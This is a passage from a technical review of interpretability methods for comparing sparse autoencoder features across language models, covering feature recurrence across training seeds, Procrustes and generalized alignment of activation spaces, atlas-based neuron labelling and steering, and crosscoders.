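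Tests on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, give similar results. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), features that were more alike across two SAEs tended to lie closer to a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues compared whole dictionaries from several methods and found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across seeds and recovery of the true directions. So recurrence is good evidence that a feature reflects something in the activations, but some features that recur will still be wrong.

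### SAE settings change the rate

How often a feature recurs depends on the kind of SAE as well as the model. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
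| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each feature. The ReLU SAE is by far the most reproducible but reconstructs the activations worst. JumpReLU seems to offer the best tradeoff here, since it cuts the share of unstable features by two-thirds compared with TopK at a similar sparsity and loses less than one point of explained variance.

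Longer training makes dictionaries more reproducible, up to a point. As the researchers increased the training budget from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, while the stable share kept rising slowly. A dictionary trained only briefly can look much less reproducible than it would with more training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports that the share of features matching between seeds had reached 20 per cent after 200 million activations and was still rising.

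Larger dictionaries often match less well. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports one-to-one matches between seeds for 92 per cent of features in a dictionary of 512, 87 per cent in one of 4,096 and 54 per cent in one of 32,768. The largest SAE also kept twice as many features active, which may account for some of the drop. In Lim and colleagues' tests on Pythia-70m, raising the number of active features from 64 to 256 cut the share of stable features from 64 per cent to 3 per cent.

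The unstable share also varies with depth. In GPT-2, it fell from 22 per cent at layer 4 to 3 per cent at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B it never exceeded about 4 per cent at the layers tested, but it reached 47 per cent in one large dictionary for Pythia-160M. One model's features may recur less often than another's because of a shorter training run or the choice of layer. An atlas therefore has to record these settings beside each rate, much as a brain study has to name its template and registration software.

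### Two SAEs can divide the same plane differently

A feature can fail to recur even when every SAE captures the activity it describes. Suppose part of a model's activity lies in a plane, and two SAEs each have three features for it. The first SAE's feature directions are 120 degrees apart, and the second SAE's are the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees within the plane.

| | First SAE | Second SAE |
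|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) | (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0), (0.5, −0.87) |
| How it writes the activation (1.5, 0.87) | 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87) | 2 × (0.5, 0.87) + 1 × (0.5, −0.87) |

No direction in one SAE has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so none of the six features has a match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets of features span the same plane, and each SAE can reconstruct every point in it exactly with at most two active features. The training loss favors neither arrangement, so the seed determines which one an SAE learns.

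In two dimensions, a random rotation would still produce matches about three times in four, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees on either side of each direction. With more dimensions, chance matches become rare, and the recurrence rate can fall close to zero.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They took the main dimensions that one SAE's unstable directions span and measured how much of another SAE's unstable directions lay within them:

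$$\frac{\lVert P_A D_B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert D_B\rVert_F^2}.$$

The columns of $D_B$ are the second SAE's unstable directions, and $P_A$ projects them onto the first SAE's subspace. The ratio is 1 in the toy example. In GPT-2, the subspace from one seed closely fit the unstable directions from other seeds. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable directions recognised another's about equally well.

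They then built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but the features for the plane had a recurrence rate of only about 0.25. The experiment shows that a shared subspace is enough to make features unstable, but the researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

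Lim and colleagues' result on crowding complicates this explanation. They had expected features in crowded regions to recur less, because an SAE has more freedom in which directions it learns there, but these features recurred more. Some might have passed the matching threshold by luck, because the other dictionary happened to contain a nearby direction. To check this, they compared when the matched features fire. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so most of the matches are real. But the check covers only features that recur, so it doesn't explain why the others don't.

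An atlas needs entries for subspaces as well as for single features. If the six features in the toy example had separate entries, the atlas would list six rare features instead of one common plane. An entry for the plane would record how reliably SAEs find it and give the individual directions as examples. One candidate in GPT-2 is the spelling of the start of a word, which different SAEs may divide into different groups of letters.

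But the subspace in GPT-2 is far too large to be a useful entry. By one measure, the unstable features effectively fill about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59 per cent of any evenly spread set of directions. Before labelling such entries, researchers would have to break the subspace into small pieces that recur separately, which nobody has yet done for a real model.

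### Making dictionaries more reproducible

Several groups have tried to make fewer features depend on the seed by changing the SAE or its training. They used different models and measures, so the figures below show the gain within each study but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Tested on | Agreement between seeds | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the features that recur | GPT-2 | Mostly stable features, from a modest number of SAEs | Compute for the extra SAEs; rarely recurring features |
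| Archetypal SAE | DINOv2, a vision model | Mean cosine rises from 0.54 to 0.93 | Freedom to place directions away from the data |
| Penalty on large weights | Pythia-70M | Strictly shared features rise from under 2% to about 35% of live ones | About 90% of the dictionary |
| Positive and negative strengths | Pythia-160M | Mean cosine rises from 0.81 to 0.87 | Some reconstruction accuracy; one meaning per feature |
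| Sparse coding without an encoder | Four vision and language models | Mean cosine of 0.84, 1.9% above the best alternative | Speed |

Gerasimov and colleagues use recurrence rates to build a new SAE from the features of several others. They pool the features, dropping any whose cosine similarity with one already in the pool is 0.7 or more, and compute a recurrence rate for each that remains. They initialize the new SAE with the 16,384 features that have the highest rates and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explains almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. On a standard set of tests, it scored slightly better for the quality of its descriptions (0.850 against 0.818) and slightly worse on two tests that remove selected features.

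Some of the pooled features became less reproducible during that last round of training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. Pooling mainly requires training extra SAEs, which anyone building a probabilistic atlas has to do anyway, so it is the most natural choice for an atlas.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, summarise the activations with 32,000 typical points and require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of those points, plus a small correction. This barely lowers explained variance, which is 89.3 per cent compared with 89.5 for TopK. In collages of known objects, the method was also better at giving each object its own feature.

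The jump in agreement may come partly from the set-up. In the code Gerasimov and colleagues published, every direction starts at one of the typical points, so runs that share those points also share a starting dictionary. The finished directions are also close together, which raises the cosine between unrelated features. Comparing random pairs of features would show by how much. The method may not carry over to language models, because the team could not get competitive reconstructions on text.

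The weight penalty comes from *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, by Jedryszek and Crook. They add the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, which drives most features to zero. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained. About 600 of these (35 per cent) were shared, compared with about 330 of 16,384 (2 per cent) without the penalty, so the number of shared features less than doubled although their share rose more than seventeenfold. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. They didn't test this by training an ordinary SAE with 1,700 features, and smaller dictionaries tend to match better in any case.

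*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) makes three changes to a TopK SAE. It allows features to have negative strengths, adds a penalty that keeps features active together from pointing in similar directions, and replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. On artificial data, the three changes together raised the mean cosine similarity between seeds from 0.61 to 0.999. On Pythia-160M, the combination gave the best reconstruction but slightly lowered the cosine similarity, from 0.81 to 0.80. Allowing negative strengths alone gave the highest cosine similarity on that model. However, a feature with negative strengths can stand for two opposite things, so its label would have to cover both.

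Their study also tests whether matched features fire on the same tokens, which most other studies leave out. With 40 features active per token, two ordinary TopK SAEs agreed on roughly 23 of them. With negative strengths, they agreed on about 31. So even when the directions match well, about a quarter of the active features can differ between SAEs. A label describes when a feature fires, so an atlas should record agreement in firing as well as in direction.

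Choi and colleagues' method has no encoder. For each activation, it searches step by step for the set of strengths that best reconstructs the activation with few active features, then updates the dictionary. The strengths of matched features had a correlation of 0.78 between seeds, 13 per cent better than the best alternative. This gain was larger than the one for directions. The search slows training, and the researchers haven't tried it on models with billions of parameters.

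An atlas should remove duplicate features before reporting any totals, because a recurring feature that appears five times in the anchor dictionary would otherwise count as five. In one check, the researchers tested a version of the method without its penalty on similar features. It scored higher for agreement on Pythia-160M, at 0.84 compared with 0.81 for the full method, but it contained 3,191 duplicates, and its score fell once the researchers removed them.

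### Ninety-six dictionaries are still one model

LanA and the GPT-2 study both report a share between 0 and 1, but Lipkin and colleagues counted people, while Gerasimov and colleagues counted repeated analyses of a single model. The second is closer to running the same person's scan through the software 96 times. A rate of 0.95 in the GPT-2 study means that the analysis reliably finds the feature in GPT-2, but it doesn't show whether another model has it.

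LanA uses fixed coordinates, so every voxel in the template has a value, even if it is zero. But in the GPT-2 study, the entries are the anchor dictionary's features, so a feature the anchor lacks has no rate, and choosing another anchor changes the list. The pooled set of features is a better list because it doesn't depend on one SAE.

Researchers have measured how often neurons, but not SAE features, recur across models trained from different seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five such GPT-2 models. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that the share grew during training, from under 5 per cent after 100,000 steps to nearly 6 per cent after 300,000. Neurons are a poor unit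 for an atlas, but the same study design is the right one for counting how often SAE features recur.

### What an atlas over models would store

An atlas of models has to record the two kinds of count separately. Suppose researchers train five SAEs on each of four models and look for two features.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | All 20 dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 50% |
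| Feature B | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 50% |

Features A and B each recur in half the dictionaries. Feature A is probably present in two of the four models and absent from the other two. All four models seem to have feature B, but SAEs often miss it. A single pooled rate would hide this difference.

Each entry would therefore need at least the following, besides its label and example texts:

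| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Rate within each model | The number of matches and the number of SAEs, such as 3 of 5 |
| Rate across models | The number of models that have the feature, out of those tested |
| Spread of direction | How closely the matched decoder directions agree within each model |
| Spread of frequency | The range of firing rates among the matched features |
| Settings | Layer, SAE type, dictionary size, training tokens, texts and matching threshold |

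The atlas's makers would also need a rule for deciding that a model lacks a feature, and the number of SAEs this requires for each model depends on the within-model rate. If SAEs find a feature half the time, five of them will all miss it only 3 per cent of the time. If they find it a quarter of the time, all five will miss it 24 per cent of the time, and the atlas would wrongly report many such features as absent.

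Training more SAEs on the same models doesn't substitute for adding models. With ten SAEs on each of ten models, a feature that appears in all 100 dictionaries has still appeared in only ten models. The lower bound on its rate across models is therefore 0.72, whereas 100 independent models would give 0.96.

The two fields for spread are needed because a match at 0.71 adds as much to a count as one at 0.99. Firing rates would show another kind of variation. If a feature fires on one token in 200 in one model and one in 5,000 in another, the second model's version may be narrower, even if the strongest examples look alike. Matches between models have to be based on correlated activity, since cosines work only within one model.

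Nobody appears to have published such an atlas. The closest projects train one dictionary for several models at once. Ognev and colleagues trained one with 32,768 entries for four models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a dictionary of the same size, also trained on four models, in which any two models share about 24 of their 32 active features on the same input. Pairs that include a fifth model, which wasn't used to train the dictionary, also share about 24. A joint dictionary gives every model the same entries from the start, so it can't show how often separately trained dictionaries would contain the same feature.

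The models needed for a first version already exist. Training ten SAEs on each of the ten Pythia models of one size (the original and the PolyPythias) would produce 100 SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained almost that many for a single layer of GPT-2.

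## Rotating activation spaces into common coordinates

Recurrence rates compare dictionaries one feature at a time. Researchers can instead follow hyperalignment by mapping each model's whole activation space into common coordinates, then reading the features there. Fitting the map doesn't require a dictionary, and it uses all of each activation, including the part an SAE fails to reconstruct.

### One rotation between two models

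Researchers run the same texts through both models, stack the activations in matrices $X_A$ and $X_B$, with one row per shared position in the text, and subtract each column's mean. The Procrustes rotation that brings model B's activations closest to model A's has the same formula as for two brains, $R=UV^\top$, where $X_B^\top X_A=U\Sigma V^\top$.

Suppose both models have a width of two, and model A's SAE has a city feature with direction (1, 0) and a chess feature with direction (0, 1). If we ignore the means, two tokens are enough to fit the rotation.

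| Token | Model A | Model B | A's SAE applied to B | Model B after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | city 1.2, chess 1.6 | (2, 0) |
| "bishop" | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | chess 0.6 | (0, 1) |

The decomposition is

$$X_B^\top X_A=\begin{pmatrix}2.4&-0.8\\3.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

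so $R$ is the first matrix on the right. Without the rotation, A's SAE reconstructs B's "Paris" activation perfectly but takes it to be mostly about chess. With the rotation, it reads both tokens correctly.

Procrustes alignment discards the singular values, 4 and 1, which measure how strongly the two models vary together along each direction. If researchers used $X_B^\top X_A$ itself as the map, "Paris" would map to (8, 0) and "bishop" to (0, 1), stretching the city axis to four times its proper length.

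McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried this on nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. An earlier forum post on the same comparison had suggested that there might be an unknown rotation. An SAE trained on one model and applied directly to another gave explained variance between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the mean. After one Procrustes rotation per layer, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were about as far from the identity matrix as random ones would be (31.99, against an expected 32.00), so the seeds don't seem to share any preferred axes.

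Reconstruction is a weak test, though. In a small model that McCann trained on bracket sequences, an SAE also explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A rotation that aligns only the means and covariances of two sets of activations could therefore restore most of the reconstruction score.

Firing patterns are more informative. McCann ran the same SAE on both models' activations and correlated each feature's activation strengths between the two. In the Pythia models, the average correlation rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, and between 15 and 51 per cent of features exceeded 0.5. Because the SAE was the same, differences between SAE seeds can't explain why the average correlations stayed well below 1. The rotation evidently aligns the spaces roughly, but many features still fire on different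 tokens.

In one of McCann's results, separately trained SAEs had decoder directions that matched at an average cosine above 0.9 before any rotation. This doesn't fit with the models differing by a random rotation, which should leave the best match for a typical direction below 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and moved little in training.

Other groups use more flexible maps. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses affine maps, which can stretch and shift as well as rotate, to transfer SAEs, steering vectors and probes (simple classifiers that read activations) between models of the same family. Initializing a larger model's SAE from a smaller model's SAE halved the training compute. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) aligned BERT models trained from different seeds with reversible neural networks, which can also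 bend the space. Shallow layers matched more closely than deep ones, and fine-tuning made the models less alike. A more flexible map usually fits better, but a good fit is then weaker evidence that the models were already alike.

### A common space for three or more models

Aligning every pair of ten models takes 45 rotations, and adding an eleventh model takes ten more. Rotating from model A to model C through model B can also give a different result from rotating directly. With a common space, each model needs only one rotation, and every route between two models gives the same result. Generalized Procrustes analysis builds such a space for models, as it does for brains.

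Voxel counts differ between brains, and widths differ between models, so researchers have to give all the activations the same number of dimensions. They can pad the narrower ones with zeros, which loses no information, or use principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions along which each model's activations vary most. PCA makes the fit smaller and less noisy, but it can easily discard a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, because such a feature adds very little variance.

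In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) pad activations with zeros so that all the models have the same number of dimensions and can be rotated into a shared space. The "barycentre" is the average of the rotated activations. To test the space, they checked whether a held-out input's nearest neighbour in another model was the same input. For 21 image models, it was 64 to 87 per cent of the time among 5,000 images, where chance is 0.02 per cent. For twelve language models from the OpenLLaMA, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, it was 55 to 97 per cent of the time among 300 texts, with two of the Qwen models doing worst.

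Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-way Representation Alignment* whether rotations are too strict. They used a separate embedding model, which turns a sentence into a single vector, for each of ten languages. They then tried to match sentences from TED talks to their translations by position in the common space.

| Method | Three languages | Ten languages | Worst pair of the ten |
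|---|---|---|---|
| A separate rotation for each pair | 57.1% | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| Generalized Procrustes | 57.2% | 43.3% | 23.6% |
| Generalized canonical correlation | 62.8% | 48.7% | 28.8% |
| Corrected Procrustes | 63.7% | 50.3% | 31.4% |

Generalized Procrustes, which rotates all the models into one common space, does no worse here than fitting each pair separately. Generalized canonical correlation analysis does better because it can also stretch and shrink directions to align the models, but this distorts the distances within each model.

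Achara and colleagues propose a corrected version that starts from the Procrustes space. For each sentence, it averages the directions the models assign to that sentence. It then trains a small network, shared by all the models, to move each vector towards that average, with a penalty for moving it too far. For one difficult pair of models, the correction raised accuracy at matching spoken captions to images from about 15 to 29 per cent.

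The correction is useful for search, but it is trained to make models agree, which makes it risky for an atlas meant to measure how much they differ. Achara and colleagues found that it becomes unreliable when the models are only weakly related, because their average is a poor target. They recommend plain rotations in that case.

The differences that remain between models after rotation are also interpretable. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) aligned four image models and measured how far each model placed each image from the group average. They used rotations because a general linear map can change the distances and angles between images within each model, while a rotation preserves them. Image models agreed better with language models reading the captions on images where the image models also agreed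 with each other, in some pairings twice as well as on other images. When they left out one image model, the disagreement among the other three partly predicted how far the omitted model would lie from their average, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43.

An atlas could store the same error for each text. If a feature fires mainly on texts that the models place differently, its coordinates are less trustworthy than the average fit suggests.

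### Five models that align at the last layer

The common space can fail at the layers that interpretability researchers most often study. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) aligned four transformers (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B) with Mamba-1.4B. They wrote 200 short texts in ten categories, such as questions, factual statements and program code. They averaged each model's activations over all the tokens in a text, then used PCA to reduce the averages to 100 dimensions.

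They fitted the rotations on 128 texts at a time and tested retrieval among 32 others, where chance accuracy is 3 per cent. For comparison, they fitted a separate, unconstrained linear map for each ordered pair of models. The last-layer ranges below cover two independently written sets of texts.

| Layer | Common space | Separate map for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter to three-quarters of the way up | 26–40% | 56–67% |
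| Last layer | 91–93% | 82–85% |

With only 128 texts, a pairwise map with up to four million adjustable numbers should overfit, and the more constrained rotations do perform better at the last layer. In the middle layers, the pairwise map's extra flexibility helps more than overfitting hurts. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are specific to each model and that rotations work only where the models have converged.

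Part of the failure may come from scale. In the middle layers of the transformers, two directions held at least 98 per cent of the variance. A linear map can rescale those directions but a rotation can't, so under rotation they dominate both the fit and the comparison. Repeating the test after rescaling each direction would show how much of the gap remains. Rotations worked well in the middle layers of McCann's Pythia models, but those models shared an architecture and training data.

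Success at the last layer is also less impressive than it looks. All five models use that layer to predict the next token, so they may agree there because their outputs have to be similar. Averaging over a whole text also keeps its topic but blurs the token-level activity that features describe.

The fitted space also worked well for only some kinds of text. A space fitted without code or foreign-language text picked the correct one of ten candidates 90 per cent of the time for commands and lists, but only 30 per cent of the time for mathematical expressions, where chance is 10 per cent. Adding code and other languages to the fitting texts raised accuracy on those categories from 45 to 84 per cent and lowered it on the original ones by only two points.

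Gabriel and colleagues then tried to use a question's position in the space to decide which of the five models should answer it. Position predicted whether Pythia would be right only because it separated arithmetic questions from factual ones. Pythia failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly. Within the factual questions, they found no significant link between position and correctness. Choosing among the models never did better than always using the strongest one.

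### Aligned spaces can still have different features

None of these rotations identifies a feature. As in hyperalignment, the whole common space can be rotated without changing the fit, so the directions of its axes depend on where the algorithm started. A researcher who labelled the first axis "city name" would be naming an arbitrary direction.

Someone could train an SAE in the common space or map an existing dictionary into it, but a good alignment doesn't guarantee that the models' own dictionaries contain the same directions. Two SAEs that split one plane into different sets of three directions, as in the earlier toy example, would differ just as much after a perfect alignment. Rotating one dictionary a further 60 degrees would make the directions match but misalign the activations.

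High retrieval accuracy also doesn't show that any single axis means quite the same thing in two models. In Saha and colleagues' common space, nine of the twelve language models had retrieval accuracy above 85 per cent, yet the average correlation between models along a single axis was only about 0.5. Retrieval can still succeed because small agreements on thousands of axes are together enough to identify one text among 300 reliably.

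Rotations make decoder directions comparable again. If $d_B$ is one of model B's decoder directions, written as a row, a researcher can rotate it to $d_BR$ and take its cosine with the directions in A's dictionary. The researcher can then match features across models with the same test used within a model. Errors in the rotation will lower the cosines, though, and the two SAEs will still differ for reasons unrelated to the rotation. A rotation fitted on whole activations is best treated as the first step in comparing features, before checking when the matched features fire.

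Sometimes the axes have to line up. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, consider two networks whose neurons apply ReLU, a function that turns negative inputs into zero. Each neuron's response has a kink where its input crosses zero. Suppose one linear map relates the networks exactly at one layer and another does so at the next. Linear maps can't create or remove kinks, so every kink that affects the second layer must appear in both networks, and the neurons that cause them must match one to one, apart from scale.

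They deduce from this that the share of neurons that match is at least $m(\varepsilon)/d$, where $d$ is the layer's width and $m(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of neurons a network of that design can use at that layer and still reach a loss of $\varepsilon$. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and reaching that loss requires at least 800, at least 80 per cent must match.

The theorem applies to neurons, where a non-linear function already fixes the axes. It does not provide preferred axes for the residual stream. Language models also seem far from meeting its conditions, because only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons recurred across GPT-2 models from different seeds. Yamins and Nayebi extend the result to approximate alignment, which would suit real networks better, but most neurons could still differ if $m(\varepsilon)$ is small.

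### Using a labelled dictionary as the reference

Atlas-Alignment avoids arbitrary axes by mapping models onto a labelled dictionary. Puri and colleagues use SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B as the target, in dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries. They map MLP neurons, not SAE features, from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned one, and one trained with help from DeepSeek's R1 model. The axes on both sides therefore have fixed meanings, although many of the neurons probably have several each.

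They fit the map on 500,000 sentences and test it on another 500,000. The result is a matrix $T$ with one row per Llama neuron and one column per atlas feature, so each row describes a neuron as a mixture of labelled features. To search for a concept, a researcher writes a query $q$ with a 1 for each relevant atlas feature and 0 elsewhere, and scores every neuron by

$$s=\widehat T\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert},$$

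where $\widehat T$ is $T$ with every row scaled to length one. A query for the atlas's chess feature found a neuron in layer 3 of the base model that responded most strongly to commentary on a chess game. The results can be looser. For a feature about dreams, the top neuron in the DeepSeek version responded most strongly to a passenger dozing off and being woken when the plane landed.

Puri and colleagues compared five ways to compute $T$. In the table, average precision measures how well the map recovers the test sentences that activate an atlas feature, averaged over 100 features. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the right neuron comes first in a search, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on. Confidence is the probability that the map assigns to the right neuron.

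| Method | How it describes a neuron | Average precision | Reciprocal rank | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | By the weights that best predict it from atlas features | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Covariance | By how it varies with each atlas feature | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Correlation | The same, with scale removed | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| SemanticLens | By the average atlas response to its strongest sentences | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
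| Procrustes | By a rotation, after scaling each sentence's activations to length one | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Random | – | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

All the figures are for layer 19 and the smaller atlas. Average precision comes from the base model and the other two scores from the instruction-tuned one.

Procrustes performs best by a wide margin, probably for the same reason as in the toy example. The covariance map is nearly the same matrix that Procrustes starts from, but it keeps the singular values, so a few patterns that vary strongly across all sentences dominate every neuron's description. Procrustes discards the singular values, which gives all the patterns equal weight and makes the descriptions easier to tell apart.

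The near-perfect retrieval score comes from a selected set of 454 neurons. For each test, the researchers generated 20 sentences from a neuron's existing description and averaged the atlas's response to them. They kept a neuron only if its description was reliable and the generated sentences activated it most strongly. The random scores match what one would expect from choosing among those 454 neurons, not among the more than 14,000 in the layer. The test therefore shows that the map can distinguish well-described neurons from one another. Whether a search of the full layer would put the right neuron first remains untested, as does how well the map handles neurons that respond to several things.

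Average precision is a harder test because it uses a random sample of atlas features and real sentences. For Procrustes, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.49 across the five layers of the base model. That is far above chance, but many of the sentences ranked near the top don't activate the atlas feature. An inherited label will often be a good starting point, but it is not yet a reliable description.

### Steering works mainly near the output

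The same scores can steer a model. Puri and colleagues add $\lambda s$ to the model's activation, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and rescale the result to the activation's original length. When they asked the instruction-tuned model for a joke and steered it with atlas features for cats and dogs, the usual joke about a scarecrow became one about a cat that joined a band. Steering with a single feature often produced endless repetition, so they combined several related ones.

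The test covered ten concepts, including gardening, video games and driving, with 16 opening phrases for each. GPT-4o mini judged whether the continuations expressed the concept. The score is the largest gain at any steering strength, as a percentage of the maximum possible gain. Random directions also score above zero, because only the best result across strengths counts.

| Where they steered | Procrustes, base | Random, base | Procrustes, instruction-tuned | Random, instruction-tuned |
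|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 6.8% | 2.9% | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| Layer 12 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Layer 19 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Layer 25 | 4.2% | 2.4% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| Layer 30 | 32.6% | 4.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| All five layers | 31.4% | 1.9% | 41.8% | 2.7% |

With the usual numbering from 0, layer 30 is the second to last in a 32-layer model, so a direction added there acts almost directly on the choice of the next word. The judge was also told to count a literal mention of the topic as success. The steering may therefore work mostly by making related words more likely, which can be done without finding the concept as the model uses it in its own processing. At layer 19, retrieval was nearly perfect, but steering the instruction-tuned model did no better than steering it with a random direction, so a neuron can respond to a concept without making the model write about it.

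### Alignment without paired inputs

All the maps so far depend on giving every model the same inputs. Researchers can sometimes match models without shared inputs by comparing the distances between clusters of vectors. Suppose the clusters for sport, law and cookery in one model lie at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another, and a second model also has three clusters at those distances. Only one pairing of the clusters preserves all three distances, so a researcher can match them without knowing what the second model's vectors represent. This fails if the distances are all equal, because every pairing then preserves them.

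Researchers first did this with text embeddings. Vec2vec learns maps between each embedding model's space and a shared space, partly by requiring that a vector translated into another model's space and back return to where it started. A simpler successor, mini-vec2vec, fits only a rotation.

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied the simpler method to brain scans of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. For fitting, they used only photographs that no two people had in common. They first learned a compact code for each person's brain activity from repeated viewings of the same photograph (up to three), which should produce similar responses.

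To align two people, they grouped each person's responses into clusters and matched the clusters by their distances. They used the matched clusters as landmarks to guess which responses corresponded, and fitted a Procrustes rotation to these guesses. They then rotated one person's responses, found their new nearest neighbours among the other's, and refitted the rotation, repeating these steps until the rotation stopped changing. Because the result depended on the initial clusters, they made ten candidate rotations for each pair of people. They kept the most consistent set, in which rotating from one person to a third through a second gave nearly the same result as rotating directly.

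Rotations fitted without paired photographs were tested on 515 photographs that everyone had seen but that were not used in the fitting. They identified the right photograph 78 per cent of the time on average, compared with 88 per cent for rotations fitted on shared photographs and 0.2 per cent by chance. Combining the pairwise rotations into one common space improved on the 78 per cent.

Paired inputs are easy to get for models whose weights are public, so an atlas would rarely need this method. It could help when only stored embeddings remain and the original texts are gone. A successful rotation is also useful evidence that the spaces are similar, because it wasn't fitted to known pairs. The inputs must still be of the same kind. In the study by Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, everyone saw photographs from one collection. If one model had been given only legal documents and another only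 recipes, their clusters would not correspond.

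## Training one dictionary for several models

Researchers can rotate the activations of several models into common coordinates and still end up with dictionaries that differ. Training a single dictionary on all the models at once avoids having to match dictionaries afterwards, because each entry has the same number in every model. Each model normally keeps its own decoder direction for an entry, since directions in different models aren't comparable. Whether an entry also means the same thing in every model depends on how the training links the models.

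In all the designs below, researchers run the same inputs through every model and train the encoders and decoders but not the models.

### Crosscoders give every model the same code

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder at Anthropic. It adds up contributions from all the models to get a single list of feature strengths, or code, for each input:

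$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a^m(x)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big).$$

Here $a^m(x)$ is model $m$'s activation on input $x$, and $W^m_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is that model's encoder matrix. Each model then has its own decoder, which reconstructs its activation $\hat a^m(x)$ from the common code. Training minimises

$$\sum_m\lVert a^m(x)-\hat a^m(x)\rVert^2+\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_m\lVert W^m_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert .$$

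The second term is a sparsity penalty, and $W^m_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ is feature $i$'s decoder direction in model $m$. Crosscoder directions vary in length, so their lengths show which models use a feature. For two models, lengths of 1 and 1 indicate a shared feature, and lengths of 1 and 0 indicate a feature exclusive to the first model.

If the penalty adds these lengths, a shared feature has a penalty of 2, the same as two exclusive features combined. If it instead treats both directions as one long vector, the shared feature's penalty is that vector's length, √2, or about 1.41, which favors sharing. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this second version doesn't produce exclusive features.

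Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, and the two shared the other 99 per cent. Almost all the shared features had similar directions in both models, though a few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions. This much overlap is unsurprising, since Anthropic made one model by fine-tuning the other.

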